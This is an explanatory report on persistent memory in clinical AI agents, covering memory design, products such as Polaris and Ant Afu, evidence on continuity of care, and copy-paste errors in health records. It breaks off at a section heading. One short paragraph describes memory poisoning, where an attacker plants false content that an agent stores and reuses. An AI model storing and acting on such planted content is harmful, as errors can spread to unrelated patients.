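# Safety requirements for AI agents with persistent memory in clinical settings

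## What is persistent memory in a clinical AI agent?

Persistent memory is information that an AI agent stores outside its underlying model and reads back in later sessions. An agent that phones a man with heart failure every month might store that he dislikes weighing himself and that he felt breathless in March. At the next call, the software adds both notes to the model's input, so he does not have to repeat himself. An error in either note would also affect that call.

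The agent is built on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue the text it receives. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, and on the text in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. The window holds the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the software adds. The conversation does not change the weights, and the window is cleared when the session ends, so the next session starts with no record of the conversation unless the software has saved something elsewhere.

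An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a record search or a database query. To find out whether a patient is due for a kidney test, an agent might search for the last result, compare its date with the recommended interval and draft an order. In the short review *Clinical AI agents*, Ardic (2026) treats such systems as an extension of clinical decision support (CDS), the software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations. Agents add the ability to plan towards a goal, use tools and change course after an intermediate result. According to Ardic, memory may support these functions, but some agents work without it, so adding it is a design choice.

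Hospitals and practices already keep long-term patient information in the electronic health record (EHR), the official account of a patient's care, which holds clinicians' notes, test results and prescriptions. An agent's memory is a second account, and the two can easily disagree. For example, OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, a help page for a consumer service, explains that a user can tell ChatGPT she no longer takes a medicine, and ChatGPT will change the medication list in her Health profile. ChatGPT cannot change her doctor's record, which will still list the medicine as current until somebody edits it.

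### The memory cycle

*When OpenClaw Meets Hospital* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for hospital agents and divides memory into three stages, which are capture, storage and recall. A finer division makes it easier to follow a single fact. Suppose an agent has stored that a patient takes 10 mg of amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, and on today's call she mentions that her doctor halved the dose because she felt dizzy.

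The cycle starts with extraction. The software gives the transcript to a language model and instructs it to pick out what is worth keeping. The model might keep the new dose and the dizziness and drop the small talk. It paraphrases what it keeps, so if the patient said "I think it's five now", the model may omit the "I think". Extraction can also start from a document in the record or a reading from a device.

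In the next step, the write, the agent adds, changes or deletes a stored item. The old dose is now a stale fact, meaning one that was true when stored but has since been superseded. The agent can update the item from 10 mg to 5 mg or delete it. If it only adds "takes 5 mg" as a new item, the store holds both doses, and the model at the next call has to work out which is current. In many systems, a language model chooses among these operations without asking anyone, while others involve the user. OpenAI, for example, distinguishes memories that a ChatGPT user has explicitly saved from information that ChatGPT derives from past chats, which can change as the system revises what is most useful to remember.

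Retrieval is the step that selects stored items and gives them to the model with a new request. If the store is small, the software can simply supply everything. For a larger store, a common method converts each item and the new request into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then selects the items whose numbers are closest to the request's. Yang and colleagues argue that this method suits clinical records poorly. For a question about a patient's medication, it may return a dosage note from three years ago and a recent report of a side effect without indicating how the two relate in time. Their design instead arranges pages in a tree with a plain-language list of contents at every level, which the agent reads to find the page it needs.

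Finally, the model either uses the retrieved memory or does not. *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin et al., 2026) gives an example from the company Hippocratic AI. A stored memory records that a patient's main motivation is to live long enough to see his daughter's wedding. When he complains about his blood pressure cuff, one model explicitly reminds him of this goal and tells him to keep measuring. A model with extra training on using memories acknowledges the nuisance, says he has much to look forward to, and asks how he sees the trade-off. In both cases, the memory was accurate and the software retrieved it. On the company's own test of this skill, in which a language model judged simulated conversations, its Polaris 4 system scored 92% and OpenAI's GPT-4o, by then an old model, scored 52%.

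### What agents store, and who shares it

Patient memory consists of stored items about one patient, such as an allergy, a preference or a reported symptom. An item should affect only that patient, but it can affect every later session about them, whichever clinician or agent is involved. Keeping each patient's memory separate takes care when people ask about their relatives. If a daughter asks about her father's blood pressure from her own account, the information she gives about him belongs in his patient memory rather than hers.

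Task memory consists of stored examples of how the agent handled earlier requests. A hospital's agent might store the question "which patients on this ward had a potassium result above 5.5?" with the database query that answered it, and retrieve both when someone asks a similar question about sodium. All users of a system often share these examples, so a faulty one can affect patients unconnected with the original request. Heidi, a commercial documentation assistant, already has a similar feature. According to Pennic (2026), in *Heidi II Launches Autonomous Clinical Agents to Execute 10M Weekly Visit Tasks*, clinicians and practice administrators can save a series of agent actions as a "Routine" that runs on a schedule across a whole panel of patients. Users choose which Routines to save, whereas an agent with task memory accumulates its own examples, but a mistake in either one repeats across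 patients.

Another kind of store holds clinicians' preferences, which is what many products mean when they advertise "memory". Heidi's *Notes that sound like you* gives the example of a doctor who always writes "T2DM" for type 2 diabetes mellitus. The software learns the abbreviation and uses it in every note. Tandem Health's *Introducing Personalised Memories* describes two scopes. Personal memories apply to one clinician's notes, and the clinician can write them or accept suggestions that Tandem derives from repeated edits. Clinic memories are set by an administrator and apply to the whole team or to one note template. Tandem checks each suggestion for patient information before showing it and discards any that might contain some. The check is meant to prevent patient information from being stored accidentally as a preference, since a preference learned from one patient's note affects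 the notes of all the others.

An assistant can also work without any of these and read the chart afresh at every request. Epic, the electronic health record company, has built assistants that answer from the record. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI roadmap, previews Factory to build and orchestrate AI agents* (2026) reports that clinicians will be able to ask one, Art, how a patient's blood pressure is trending, and that another, Emmie, answers patients' questions in the context of their medical record. OpenAI's product for hospitals can also read Epic charts, through a read-only plugin. Reading the chart this way requires no separate store of patient facts, although a product may keep one for other purposes.

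The difference matters when someone finds a mistake. If a nurse corrects an allergy in the chart, an assistant that re-reads the chart gets the corrected entry at the next request, but an agent with a stored copy of the old allergy may keep using it. An assistant that relies on re-reading still picks up any errors left in the chart and misses anything no one recorded there, such as a patient's dislike of being weighed. Some makers deliberately accept this gap. BastionGPT, an assistant for clinicians, does not carry a treatment plan from one chat to the next, so users attach the document again when they need it. The company says it will reconsider once software can filter sensitive information "with complete certainty".

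Changing the model's weights is different from storing an item in a database. Further training on patient conversations would alter the numbers inside the model and affect everyone who uses it. Nobody could then find the sentence about amlodipine in the model or delete it. A database item is separate from the model, so an operator can read, correct or remove it without changing the model. A system can also store memories without training on them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, for example, supports memory, but OpenAI does not train its models on what clinicians enter. In the consumer service, OpenAI does not train its foundation models on the medical records that people connect to Health in ChatGPT, but it may use conversations that refer to those records, depending on the user's settings.

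### How memory works in Polaris 3.0

Hippocratic AI makes voice agents that talk with patients by telephone. *Multicall Memory in an AI Care Agent for Chronic Care Management* (Sanz Ausin, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2026), written by the company's staff, describes how memory works in Polaris 3.0, which made and received calls about conditions such as diabetes, hypertension and heart disease. The paper defines a memory as a self-contained piece of information about a patient. It may be clinical, such as medical history or a fear about treatment, or personal, such as family, hobbies or a former career. For example, if a patient asks about tracking her weight, the system can store that, and on a later call the agent can use it to recommend daily weighing as a check for fluid retention.

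The writing happens after the patient has hung up. A single language model, a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters that Hippocratic AI had trained further, does all of it under a succession of different prompts. Each prompt has the same four parts: an instruction, some worked examples, the conversation that has just ended, and the list of memories from before. After a first call that list is empty. The stages run in this order:

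1. The model looks for existing memories that the conversation has changed, and rewrites each one so that it combines the old information with the new.
2. Under a second prompt, it looks through the remaining memories for any that are out of date or that the patient has contradicted, and the system deletes them.
3. A third prompt asks for information that no existing memory covers, and the system stores it as new items.
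4. A last check inspects every new or rewritten memory for controversial or private content, and discards it if it contains such things as political views, opinions about race or gender, social security numbers or passwords.

The memories that survive are stored in a database that complies with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. At the next call, the system gives the conversational model all of the patient's memories at once. Without a search step, the system can't fail to retrieve a relevant memory, but it also doesn't filter out irrelevant ones. The model then decides whether to raise a memory itself or wait until the patient mentions something related. In the company's study of 4,415 calls, the agent referred to as many as 22 memories in a single call. Calls that used more memories ran longer, but patients did not rate them measurably higher.

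In the amlodipine example, the first stage would replace the 10 mg item with one that gives the new dose. Sanz Ausin and colleagues write that updated memories "are overwritten", but also that memories "were versioned" before storage. Both statements can be true, since the system may keep every earlier wording or only attach a version number that rises with each change. Sanz Ausin and colleagues do not say which it does, whether a deleted memory leaves a trace, or whether anyone can restore an earlier version. A clinician who wanted to know what dose the agent had stored in April would need this information.

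Provenance is the link from a stored item to its source, author and date. Polaris 3.0 links memories to patient records, but its published description omits most of what provenance would require. It mentions no link from a memory back to the words in the call that produced it, and no point at which a clinician or the patient approves an item. The final check looks for forbidden subjects, so it would not catch a false statement about a dose.

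Yang and colleagues' hospital design records every change to a document as a new event and never erases the earlier ones. Each event includes the document's identity, the page that changed, the role of the agent that made the change, and a version number that only goes up. Anyone with access could replay the events and see, for example, when a dose changed from 10 mg to 5 mg and which agent changed it. The design is a proposal that no hospital has yet reported running, but it doesn't require any technical advance. Its drawback is that old and sensitive items stay on file.

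In Hippocratic AI's later Polaris 4, Mukherjee and colleagues describe memories as context that is not in the EHR, such as motivations and long-term goals. The system retrieves these memories dynamically for each call. The company released Polaris 6 Ultra in November 2026 (Pennic, 2026, *Hippocratic AI Unveils Polaris 6 Ultra to Deliver Real-Time Bedside Intuition*), so patients today may not encounter the overwriting in version 3.0.

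### Where such memory is in use

The largest deployment is probably in China, where the financial technology company Ant Group runs a health app called Ant Afu. The app had more than 15 million monthly active users in late 2025, when Ant changed its name from AQ, according to *Ant Afu Has Become China's Top AI Health Management App* (Qian, 2025). *Ant upgrades AQ for Doctor in China health platform* (Mitchell, 2026), which still uses the older name, reports that by August 2026 the app had more than 100 million total users and Ant had connected it to a platform where doctors hold consultations and manage patients. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Ant, write in *MedMemoryBench* that the agent helps people manage chronic disease, follows up with them and guides their use of medicines. They consider memory essential for this because the agent must track changing patient profiles,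 medication histories and safety constraints such as severe allergies. They also report that in their own deployments, retrieval often misses items it should find and returns items it should not.

In the United States, the telehealth company Hims & Hers extended an agent with memory to Hims weight-loss patients in September 2026. Pennic (2026), in *Hims Launches AI-Native Weight Loss Care Platform Featuring Closed-Loop Action Engine*, lists four tiers:

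- facts from intake, such as the patient's goals and earlier attempts to lose weight
- data that arrive without the patient saying anything, including the current drug, the dose steps, the days since the last injection and the trend in weight
- what the patient has said in earlier sessions, such as the obstacles they face
- the dialogue of the session in progress

The last tier is ordinary context, which disappears when the session ends unless the agent saves something from it. The other tiers persist and work together. For example, when a patient logs nausea, the software can check whether the dose went up three days earlier, then either offer guidance if the problem is mild or pass the case to a clinician with the relevant history.

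Health in ChatGPT, a consumer service from OpenAI, is a borderline case of clinical use. Conversations in it can create memories if the user has memory switched on, but records the user connects do not create them directly. OpenAI states that the service is not for diagnosis or treatment and points healthcare organisations to its other products.

In products for clinicians, memory mostly holds information about the clinician. According to Pennic's account of Heidi's October 2026 launch, the product handles 2.8 million patient interactions a week and has a memory that learns each clinician's preferences from edits. Heidi's own help page, *Memory and Defaults*, uses the same name for something more modest, a list of word replacements and text snippets that the clinician enters or imports. A supplier could therefore tell a hospital that its product "has memory" whether it stores a list of abbreviations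 or a file on every patient.

### The hazards of remembering

Items about patients carry the heavier risks, and the first is that an error can spread without anyone intending harm. If a model mishears a dose in an ordinary chat, the mistake affects one conversation, but if the agent writes the wrong dose to memory, every later session can start from it. Each new note or recommendation that relies on that dose then makes the mistake look better supported. The published study of Polaris 3.0 gives no error rate because Sanz Ausin and colleagues could not assess whether the memories in their calls were accurate.

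The second hazard is the poisoned record. In memory poisoning, an attacker deliberately gets an agent to store false or harmful content so that it affects later answers. An attacker who can put text where the agent will read and save it does not need to be present when the harm occurs. In a shared task memory, the person harmed may be a patient the attacker has never heard of.

The third is loss of privacy. The filter in Polaris 3.0 discards passwords and political opinions, but the system is designed to keep details of illnesses, fears and family circumstances. Each call adds to the file, so someone who gains access to it, or an agent that repeats an item to the wrong listener, can disclose more than a single conversation could have contained.

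## Does remembering patients improve their care?

An agent that stored nothing about its patients would avoid all three hazards, but it could miss signs that a patient is getting worse. A man with heart failure might tell an agent in March that he gets breathless on the stairs, and in April that he gets breathless crossing a room. Each complaint is common among such patients, but together they show that his illness is getting worse quickly. An agent that had not stored the March complaint would miss this unless someone had entered that complaint in his chart. A safety rule that made agents forget could therefore harm patients, to the extent that remembering improves their care.

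### Continuity of care with human doctors

The strongest evidence that remembering helps comes from studies of patients who keep seeing the same doctor. *Personal GP continuity improves healthcare outcomes in primary care populations* (Engström, André and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 18 studies from nine countries with more than 15 million patients. The studies measured continuity either by how long a patient had had the same general practitioner (GP) or by the share of consultations with the same GP. The review concluded with moderate certainty that higher continuity probably reduces premature deaths and hospital admissions by 10–15% each, and emergency department visits by 10–20%. The estimate for deaths came from four studies with 5.6 million patients. In one of these, from Norway, people who had had the same GP for two to three years had 8% lower odds of dying than those who had had the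 same GP for one year. The odds were 25% lower for people who had had the same GP for more than 15 years.

Similar findings exist for chronically ill and older people, whom many agents with memory serve. *Continuity and breaches in GP care and their associations with mortality*, a Norwegian registry study, covered patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. Those who saw their own GP for less than a quarter of their consultations about the disease had a 47% higher risk of dying within two years than those who saw their own GP for at least three quarters. In *Primary Health Care Services and Continuity of Care*, a national study of older people receiving home care, continuity was associated with more benefit than any other feature of primary care it examined.

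All 18 studies in the review were observational, so they cannot prove that continuity saved lives. Healthier people may find it easier to keep one GP, and practices with high continuity may have better staffing. The researchers adjusted for patients' illnesses. Eight of the studies also measured continuity before the period in which they counted outcomes, which makes it less likely that the link arose because illness disrupted continuity.

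Some results point the other way. *The Association of Longitudinal and Interpersonal Continuity of Care* followed 1,219 people on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people. Patients who reported a longer relationship with their doctor were less likely to die, but on seven measures calculated from insurance claims, higher continuity was associated with more deaths. *Mortality and continuity of care* (Geroldinger, Sauter et al., 2018) studied 51,717 Austrians taking diabetes drugs. It found no association between continuity with GPs and mortality, but continuity across all kinds of doctor was associated with higher mortality. This may be partly because a patient who never gets to a specialist can score high on the second measure. *Effects of continuity of care on health outcomes*, a review of studies on diabetes and high blood pressure, found lower mortality and fewer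 complications with high continuity but hardly any change in health indicators. If better disease control explained the lower mortality, those indicators should have improved too.

Even if the benefit is real, only part of it is likely to carry over to software. Engström and colleagues distinguish informational continuity (access to data about earlier care and personal circumstances) from relational continuity (an ongoing relationship with a doctor). An agent's memory of patients mainly provides informational continuity, whereas the 18 studies measured how often patients saw the same person. A patient who sees a different GP in the same practice usually still has the same written record, so the studies largely compare doctors who know the patient with doctors who only have access to her record.

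An agent's memory could hold some of what a familiar doctor knows, such as a patient's fear of hospitals or the fact that her husband manages her pills. Other benefits of familiarity are harder to store. Repeated contact increases a GP's sense of responsibility for a patient and helps the GP notice when the patient looks different from usual. It also gradually builds trust, which makes patients more likely to take what the doctor prescribes. One study cited by Engström and colleagues found that patients needed eight consultations with a GP to have an even chance of feeling that the relationship was "deep". Familiarity can also do harm, since an empathetic GP may delay a diagnosis by putting off a difficult subject.

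### The Polaris call study

Hippocratic AI studied memory in its own telephone service. Sanz Ausin and colleagues analysed 4,415 calls from May 2024 to March 2025 between the Polaris 3.0 agent and 4,189 patients, whose mean age was 72. The agent used memories in only 250 calls (5.7%), averaging 2.6 in those calls.

The researchers tested whether calls with more memories lasted longer, adjusting for the patient's age, sex and region and for who placed the call. Each additional memory was associated with 2.47 more minutes, in calls that averaged 15.5 minutes. Among the 2,162 calls in which the patient stayed on the line to the end, the increase was only 0.54 minutes per memory. The agent ended these calls by asking patients to rate the call out of ten and say how likely they were to recommend the service. Neither score changed detectably with the number of memories.

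Sanz Ausin and colleagues interpret the extra minutes as engagement, but longer calls could contain more memories even if memories had no effect on length, because the agent has more time to mention them. If a patient hangs up after one minute, the agent has no time to bring up his daughter's wedding. Consistent with this explanation, the association fell from 2.47 to 0.54 minutes when the researchers excluded calls that ended early, so early hang-ups seem to account for much of it.

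The paper gives two main replies to this possibility. The first is that the stock of memories is fixed before a call begins. This is true, but the analysis counted the memories the agent used, and that number can grow during the call. The second is that the association persisted within the 250 calls that used memory, at 1.83 minutes per memory. But longer calls in that group also had more room for a second or third memory, so reverse causation would produce the same pattern. The paper's 95% confidence interval for this estimate, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, is 3.14 to 5.73 minutes. That range excludes 1.83, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong.

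The number of calls that used memory is also hard to explain. The agent has no memories of a patient on the first call. With 4,415 calls and 4,189 patients, at most 226 calls in the data can be repeats, yet the paper reports 250 calls that used memory. Calls made before the study period might explain the surplus, but the paper does not mention any. With so few repeats, the analysis probably compares first calls with later ones more than it compares calls with and without memory. Patients who accept a second call may like talking to the agent, whatever it remembers.

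The satisfaction result is weak for a different reason. The study had low statistical power, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Only about 1,900 completed calls had ratings, and few of those can have involved memory. Patients rated the call on a ten-point scale, giving their scores to the agent they were rating, and the average was already 8.8, which left little room for improvement. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.04 points per memory to a rise of 0.11.

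Eight of the nine authors work for Hippocratic AI, which funded the research and paid the ninth for his work on it. The company has a commercial interest in treating longer calls as a success, but call length is not a health outcome. A call may run long because the patient describes a worrying symptom or has to correct the agent about a medicine she no longer takes. The study did not measure blood pressure, missed doses or hospital admissions.

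### Google's tests of AMIE

Google has tested a research system that manages illness over several visits, although with actors instead of patients. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin et al., 2025) describes the system, a version of the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) with two agents. One talks to the patient and keeps a summary of the case, a list of possible diagnoses and a current plan from one visit to the next. The other consults clinical guidelines and writes the plan.

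The researchers compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 invented cases from five areas of medicine. Each case had three visits by text chat, with new symptoms, test results and responses to treatment at the later visits. For each case, the same actor consulted both AMIE and a physician, in random order. Specialists then rated the plans without knowing which were AMIE's.

At the first visit, the specialists judged 88% of AMIE's plans appropriate overall, compared with 74% of the physicians' plans. The difference was no longer significant at the second and third visits. AMIE's treatment recommendations were precise enough more often than the physicians' at every visit (94% vs. 67% at the first and 91% vs. 70% at the third). For recommended tests, both scored 91% for precision at the first visit, but AMIE scored higher at the second (99% vs. 84%) and third (100% vs. 88%).

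An agent that carries information forward can thus match physicians over three simulated visits. The study did not test AMIE without stored information, so how much that information contributed is unknown. AMIE's lead in overall appropriateness was clearest at the first visit, when it had no stored information from earlier visits. Its lead on the precision of tests appeared only at the second and third visits, so memory might have contributed, but the guidelines or the underlying model could equally explain it.

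The study was also an easy test of human memory. The cases spanned weeks or months, but the actual visits were only one or two days apart, which Palepu and colleagues think probably helped the physicians. *Nature* published the study in June 2026 (Nature Asia, 2026). In the accompanying *Peer Review File*, one referee asked whether the physicians could take notes and review them, since AMIE could store data between visits. Another referee pointed to additional simulations in which a newer Gemini model, without AMIE's extra components, substantially outperformed the AMIE version the actors had used.

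*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) was Google's first clinical study of AMIE. At a primary care clinic in Boston, 100 patients each completed one text chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, so the study did not test memory across visits. Physicians watched every chat and never had to stop one for safety reasons. For 88 of the 98 patients who attended their appointment, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one. Evaluators who did not know the source of each plan found no significant difference in safety between AMIE's plans and the clinicians', but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The study had no comparison group of patients who did not use AMIE.

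The study does show a drawback of starting afresh. All the patients were already registered at the clinic, but AMIE had no connection to its records. The supervising physicians noted that older patients often took a long time, partly because they typed slowly and partly because they had long medication lists and complex histories. Stored information could spare them some of that work, as could access to the chart, but it would not prevent every mistake. One supervisor had to correct AMIE when it took the date of a past operation to be in the future.

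Google Research announced a larger trial with Included Health, a US healthcare provider, in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes the trial as ongoing, and no results appear to be public yet.

### Comparing the same agent with and without memory

To isolate the effect of memory, researchers would need to give patients the same agent and switch its memory on for only some of them. No published trial appears to have done this and measured the patients' health. The closest comparisons use simulated patients, or give healthy volunteers agents with different amounts of memory.

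*MedEvoEval* (2026) ran a simulated doctor agent through the same 500 cases several times. Without memory, it passed 5.6% of them. With a memory that began empty and filled as it worked, it passed 9.6% on the first run and 28.4% on the third. By the third run it had already seen every case twice, so part of that gain may come from recalling the cases. But on 200 new cases from the same source, the agent with memory still needed fewer turns and scored higher overall than the agent without it. This is evidence for task memory, since the agent was learning from other cases rather than following one patient over time.

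*MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested a stress-support chatbot for four weeks with 60 adults from a university community. The chatbot remembered earlier conversations with all participants, and for one group it also remembered data from a ring that tracked sleep, heart rate and activity. Stress scores fell by 14.2% in the ring-data group and by 3.6% in the other, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants in the ring-data group praised the chatbot's personalisation about three times as often (44.4% against 14.3%).

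The groups differed in ways besides memory. The researchers did not assign people at random, and one recruitment flyer invited people to try a smart ring, so the group it recruited may have started out more enthusiastic. That group's chatbot also wrote a personal opening message for each session, while the other group's chatbot used a fixed template. The study excluded anyone who reported a mental health diagnosis, so it provides little evidence about patients.

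Other researchers have left memory out deliberately. In *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025), a pilot randomised trial with Afghan women, the chatbot did not recall past conversations because the researchers feared that doing so would make participants uneasy. They suggested giving memory to some participants in a later trial to learn how continuity affects the results. Sanz Ausin and colleagues likewise propose enabling memory for only some patients.

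Remembering patients may improve their care, but early benefits may not last. Earlier studies cited by Sanz Ausin and colleagues found that people disclose more to a chatbot that remembers them, and that users of therapy apps with memory had sessions 2.4 times as often as users of apps without it. A patient who says more may mention an important symptom. However, *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that mental health studies of AI rarely follow people up, and that in some of those that did, the initial improvement shrank or disappeared.

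A trial measuring health outcomes would have to be much larger than these. Suppose a fifth of patients would normally go into hospital within a year, and that memory reduced admissions by 10–15%, the reduction Engström and colleagues estimate for continuity with a GP. By a standard calculation, researchers would need roughly 2,600 to 6,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hippocratic AI's agent spoke with 4,189 patients in ten months, and Ant Afu has millions of users, so the larger operators could recruit enough people.

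## What do copied notes in health records show about how errors spread?

An agent that reuses what it has stored will sometimes reuse a mistake. Hospitals have had a similar problem for decades, because clinicians often copy old text from one note into the next. Researchers have measured how much clinicians copy, checked some of the copied statements, and described patients who were harmed.

### Why clinicians copy

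In copy-paste, a clinician inserts part of an earlier document, such as a colleague's assessment, into a new note. In copy-forward, the clinician duplicates a whole earlier note and edits it to fit the present visit. With templated text, the software automatically fills a standard form with data such as recent laboratory results. Copied text therefore describes the patient as someone saw her earlier, while a template can include results from the same day.

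Corby, Ash and colleagues (2025), in *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, interviewed 22 clinicians and students at one academic institution in 2023. One interviewee called copying a "necessary evil" and another "a survival mechanism". Interviewees described pressure to see more patients without more time to write notes. They also saw advantages, saying that copying a plan helps colleagues follow the same course and that pasting a radiologist's report avoids mistakes from rewording it. All of them said that copying could add errors to notes, and some felt guilty about relying on it. The interviewees were volunteers, so the study cannot show how common such feelings are.

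For *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery*, Lee, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) observed surgical teams at a US teaching hospital for about 100 hours. Surgeons blamed unclear billing rules for much of the length of their notes, and copying text was one way they coped. In one case, a resident (a doctor in specialist training) wrote in the plan that a patient's feeding tube was out, but text copied from the day before still showed it in place. The resident said that checking and editing the copied text every time was tedious. One senior surgeon said that editing copied notes properly was not worth the time, so errors "compound upon each other".

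The design of hospital records also encourages copying, because each author usually has to write a separate document for each visit or day. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, argue that copying is a rational response to this design. Some facts stay true and relevant for years, and the main way to keep them in view is to paste them into the latest note. Persistent memory would be another way to keep such facts in view.

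### Errors in one intensive care unit

In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) analysed 60,127 daily progress notes written between 2017 and 2022 in one intensive care unit in Portland, Oregon. The unit's record software logs the origin of every character. In residents' notes, the share of copied text rose from 42% to 56%, while the share they typed or dictated themselves fell from 18% to 9%. The notes also became 21% longer. Senior doctors wrote much shorter notes, and their share of copied text did not change significantly.

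A reviewer looked for errors in a random sample of residents' notes from 2022, of which 173 remained after exclusions. The reviewer highlighted the copied text, hid the rest, and compared the copied statements with other parts of the record from the previous 24 hours, such as orders, drug administration records and imaging reports. All 173 notes contained copied text, and 46% included text from another author. In 18 notes, the physical examination consisted entirely of another author's words.

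The reviewer found 521 errors, an average of three per note, and 86% of the notes had at least one. Grattan and colleagues divide them into three types:

- **Omission (61%)**: the text left out something that had happened. For example, a patient had an order for the antibiotic ampicillin every four hours, but the plan did not mention it.
- **Commission (28%)**: the text described a different action from the one taken. One note said the team was withholding quetiapine, an antipsychotic, but the patient was still receiving it.
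- **Temporal (11%)**: the text described a situation that had since changed. One note said that the oxygen level in a patient's central veins had improved and that the team was stopping dobutamine, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat. The level had since fallen, and the patient was back on the drug.

The 86% figure is a poor guide to how many errors copying causes, mainly because it includes omissions. A doctor who types a plan from scratch can also forget the ampicillin. *Lost in transcription* (2025), a study of surgical ward rounds, found that nearly a third of the discussion most important to patients' care was missing from their notes. Copying may explain some inaccuracies there too, but so may interruptions and lack of time. The Portland reviewer did not check typed text for errors, so the study has no error rate for typed text to compare with. If a resident had typed the ampicillin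 order beneath a copied plan, a reviewer looking only at the copied part could have counted it as missing. Without omissions, 201 errors remain, or slightly more than one per note.

Copying probably did not cause most of the errors, because the share of copied text in a note had no detectable association with errors of omission or commission. Notes with more copied text did tend to have more temporal errors, but the correlation was weak (rho = 0.22, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). Temporal errors also became slightly more common the longer a patient had been in hospital (rho = 0.15).

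However, the temporal category may be too narrow. One copied note said "No new imaging" although the patient had had two scans in the past day. Grattan and colleagues class this as an error of commission, but the statement came from a note written two days earlier and may well have been true then. If so, it was an outdated fact, and copying preserved such facts more often than the 11% figure indicates. The study had only one reviewer, and a second might have classified such cases differently.

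Other limitations mean the true error rate could be higher or lower than reported. The reviewer probably missed some errors because the record contained nothing to check patients' accounts of their symptoms against. The timing of some orders may also have made correct notes look wrong. The study covered a single unit, where patients' conditions change quickly, and did not assess whether any of the errors affected care.

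### Earlier measurements of copying

Estimates of copying vary widely with the method. *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* (Zhang, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2017) summarises several, some of them from the US health system for military veterans. Researchers who checked veterans' notes by hand found copied text in about 20% of them. A computer search of other veterans' notes found it in only 9%, but counted a match only if at least 40 consecutive words were identical. Neither figure measures how much of each note was copied. A study that did measure this found that 54% of the information in hospital progress notes was redundant. Zhang and colleagues used software to identify sentences that added nothing new, and classed 61% of outpatient text and 68% of inpatient text as redundant. All the patients in their study had received organ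 transplants, so the records may be unusually repetitive.

In a much larger study, Steinkamp and colleagues analyzed 104 million notes from the University of Pennsylvania's health system. They counted a word as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the patient's record. Half of the text was duplicated, and the share rose from 33% in notes from 2015 to 54% in notes from 2020. Nearly half of the duplicated text came from a different author. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (2021) compared each note only with the same author's previous one, so it would have missed this text.

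Duplicated text can be correct, since a patient's blood group or past operations should read the same each time, but it makes new information harder to find. Steinkamp and colleagues estimate that a doctor seeing ten typical patients in a day would have to read about 85 single-spaced pages to review their records in full. They also describe "viral copies of errata", mistakes that spread through a record until there are too many copies to correct.

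### How copied statements have harmed patients

There is little direct evidence that copying notes harms patients. *Safe Practices for Copy and Paste in the EHR* (Tsou, Lehmann and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 51 publications and found only two studies that linked copying to clinical outcomes. In one, researchers searched 212,165 visits for missed diagnoses that led to unplanned care within 14 days and found 190. Clinicians had copied earlier notes in 7.4% of these cases, and copying mistakes contributed to 35.7% of those, or about five patients (2.6% of the missed diagnoses). The search could not detect harm that took longer than two weeks to appear.

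The other study concerned advice to people with diabetes about diet, exercise and weight. Patients whose notes contained freshly worded records of this advice reached their blood sugar targets sooner. Patients with copied records reached them no sooner than patients with no record of the advice. One possible explanation is that some of the copied sentences described conversations that had not taken place at that visit.

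Two cases show how copying can contribute to harm. A cancer patient with a history of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, went into hospital with dehydration. His admission note included a plan to give him heparin to prevent another clot, but nobody ordered the drug. After he moved to another service, doctors copied the plan for five days, presumably believing he was getting heparin. Soon after going home, he had another embolism. In the other case, an infant's first note wrongly recorded no exposure to tuberculosis, although the child had recently travelled to a country where the disease is common. Clinicians copied the error for two weeks before the child was found to have tuberculous meningitis, which left lasting damage.

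Clinicians can also copy an old assessment instead of making a new one. *Preventing copy and paste errors in EHRs*, guidance from the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, gives one such case as a warning. An emergency department told a man with possible heart disease to see his own doctor for a stress test. Over the next two years, the doctor copied the same assessment and plan across 12 visits without diagnosing the disease. The man died of a heart attack, and the doctor was legally liable.

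Sometimes the correct information is elsewhere in the record. *"Copy and Paste" Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records*, published on the US government patient safety website PSNet, describes a motorcyclist whose doctors' notes repeated the same examination findings from his fifth to his tenth day in hospital, including "moves all extremities". On the ninth day, a nurse recorded that he could not move his legs. Four days later, a scan revealed a large collection of blood pressing on his spinal cord. Surgeons operated, but six months later he still had almost complete paralysis below the neck. The repeated text may have hidden his decline, although poor communication between nurses and doctors could also explain the delay.

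In most of these cases, the original mistake was someone's failure to order the heparin or ask properly about tuberculosis. Copying then made the mistake look like settled information, so later clinicians had less reason to question it.

A copied error may persist even after someone corrects it. *Sloppy and Paste* (Hirschtick, 2012) describes a 78-year-old man with chest pain whose record listed "PE" in his medical history. An emergency doctor took this to mean pulmonary embolism and ordered a scan. When the patient said he had never had an embolism, the doctor searched back nearly a decade and found that "PE" had originally stood for "physical examination". Someone had probably pasted it under the wrong heading, and others then copied it. The doctor added a correction, but Hirschtick points out that it was a single entry in a record that listed the embolism many times. A later doctor who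 copied from an older note could reintroduce the error.

### What happens when hospitals restrict copying

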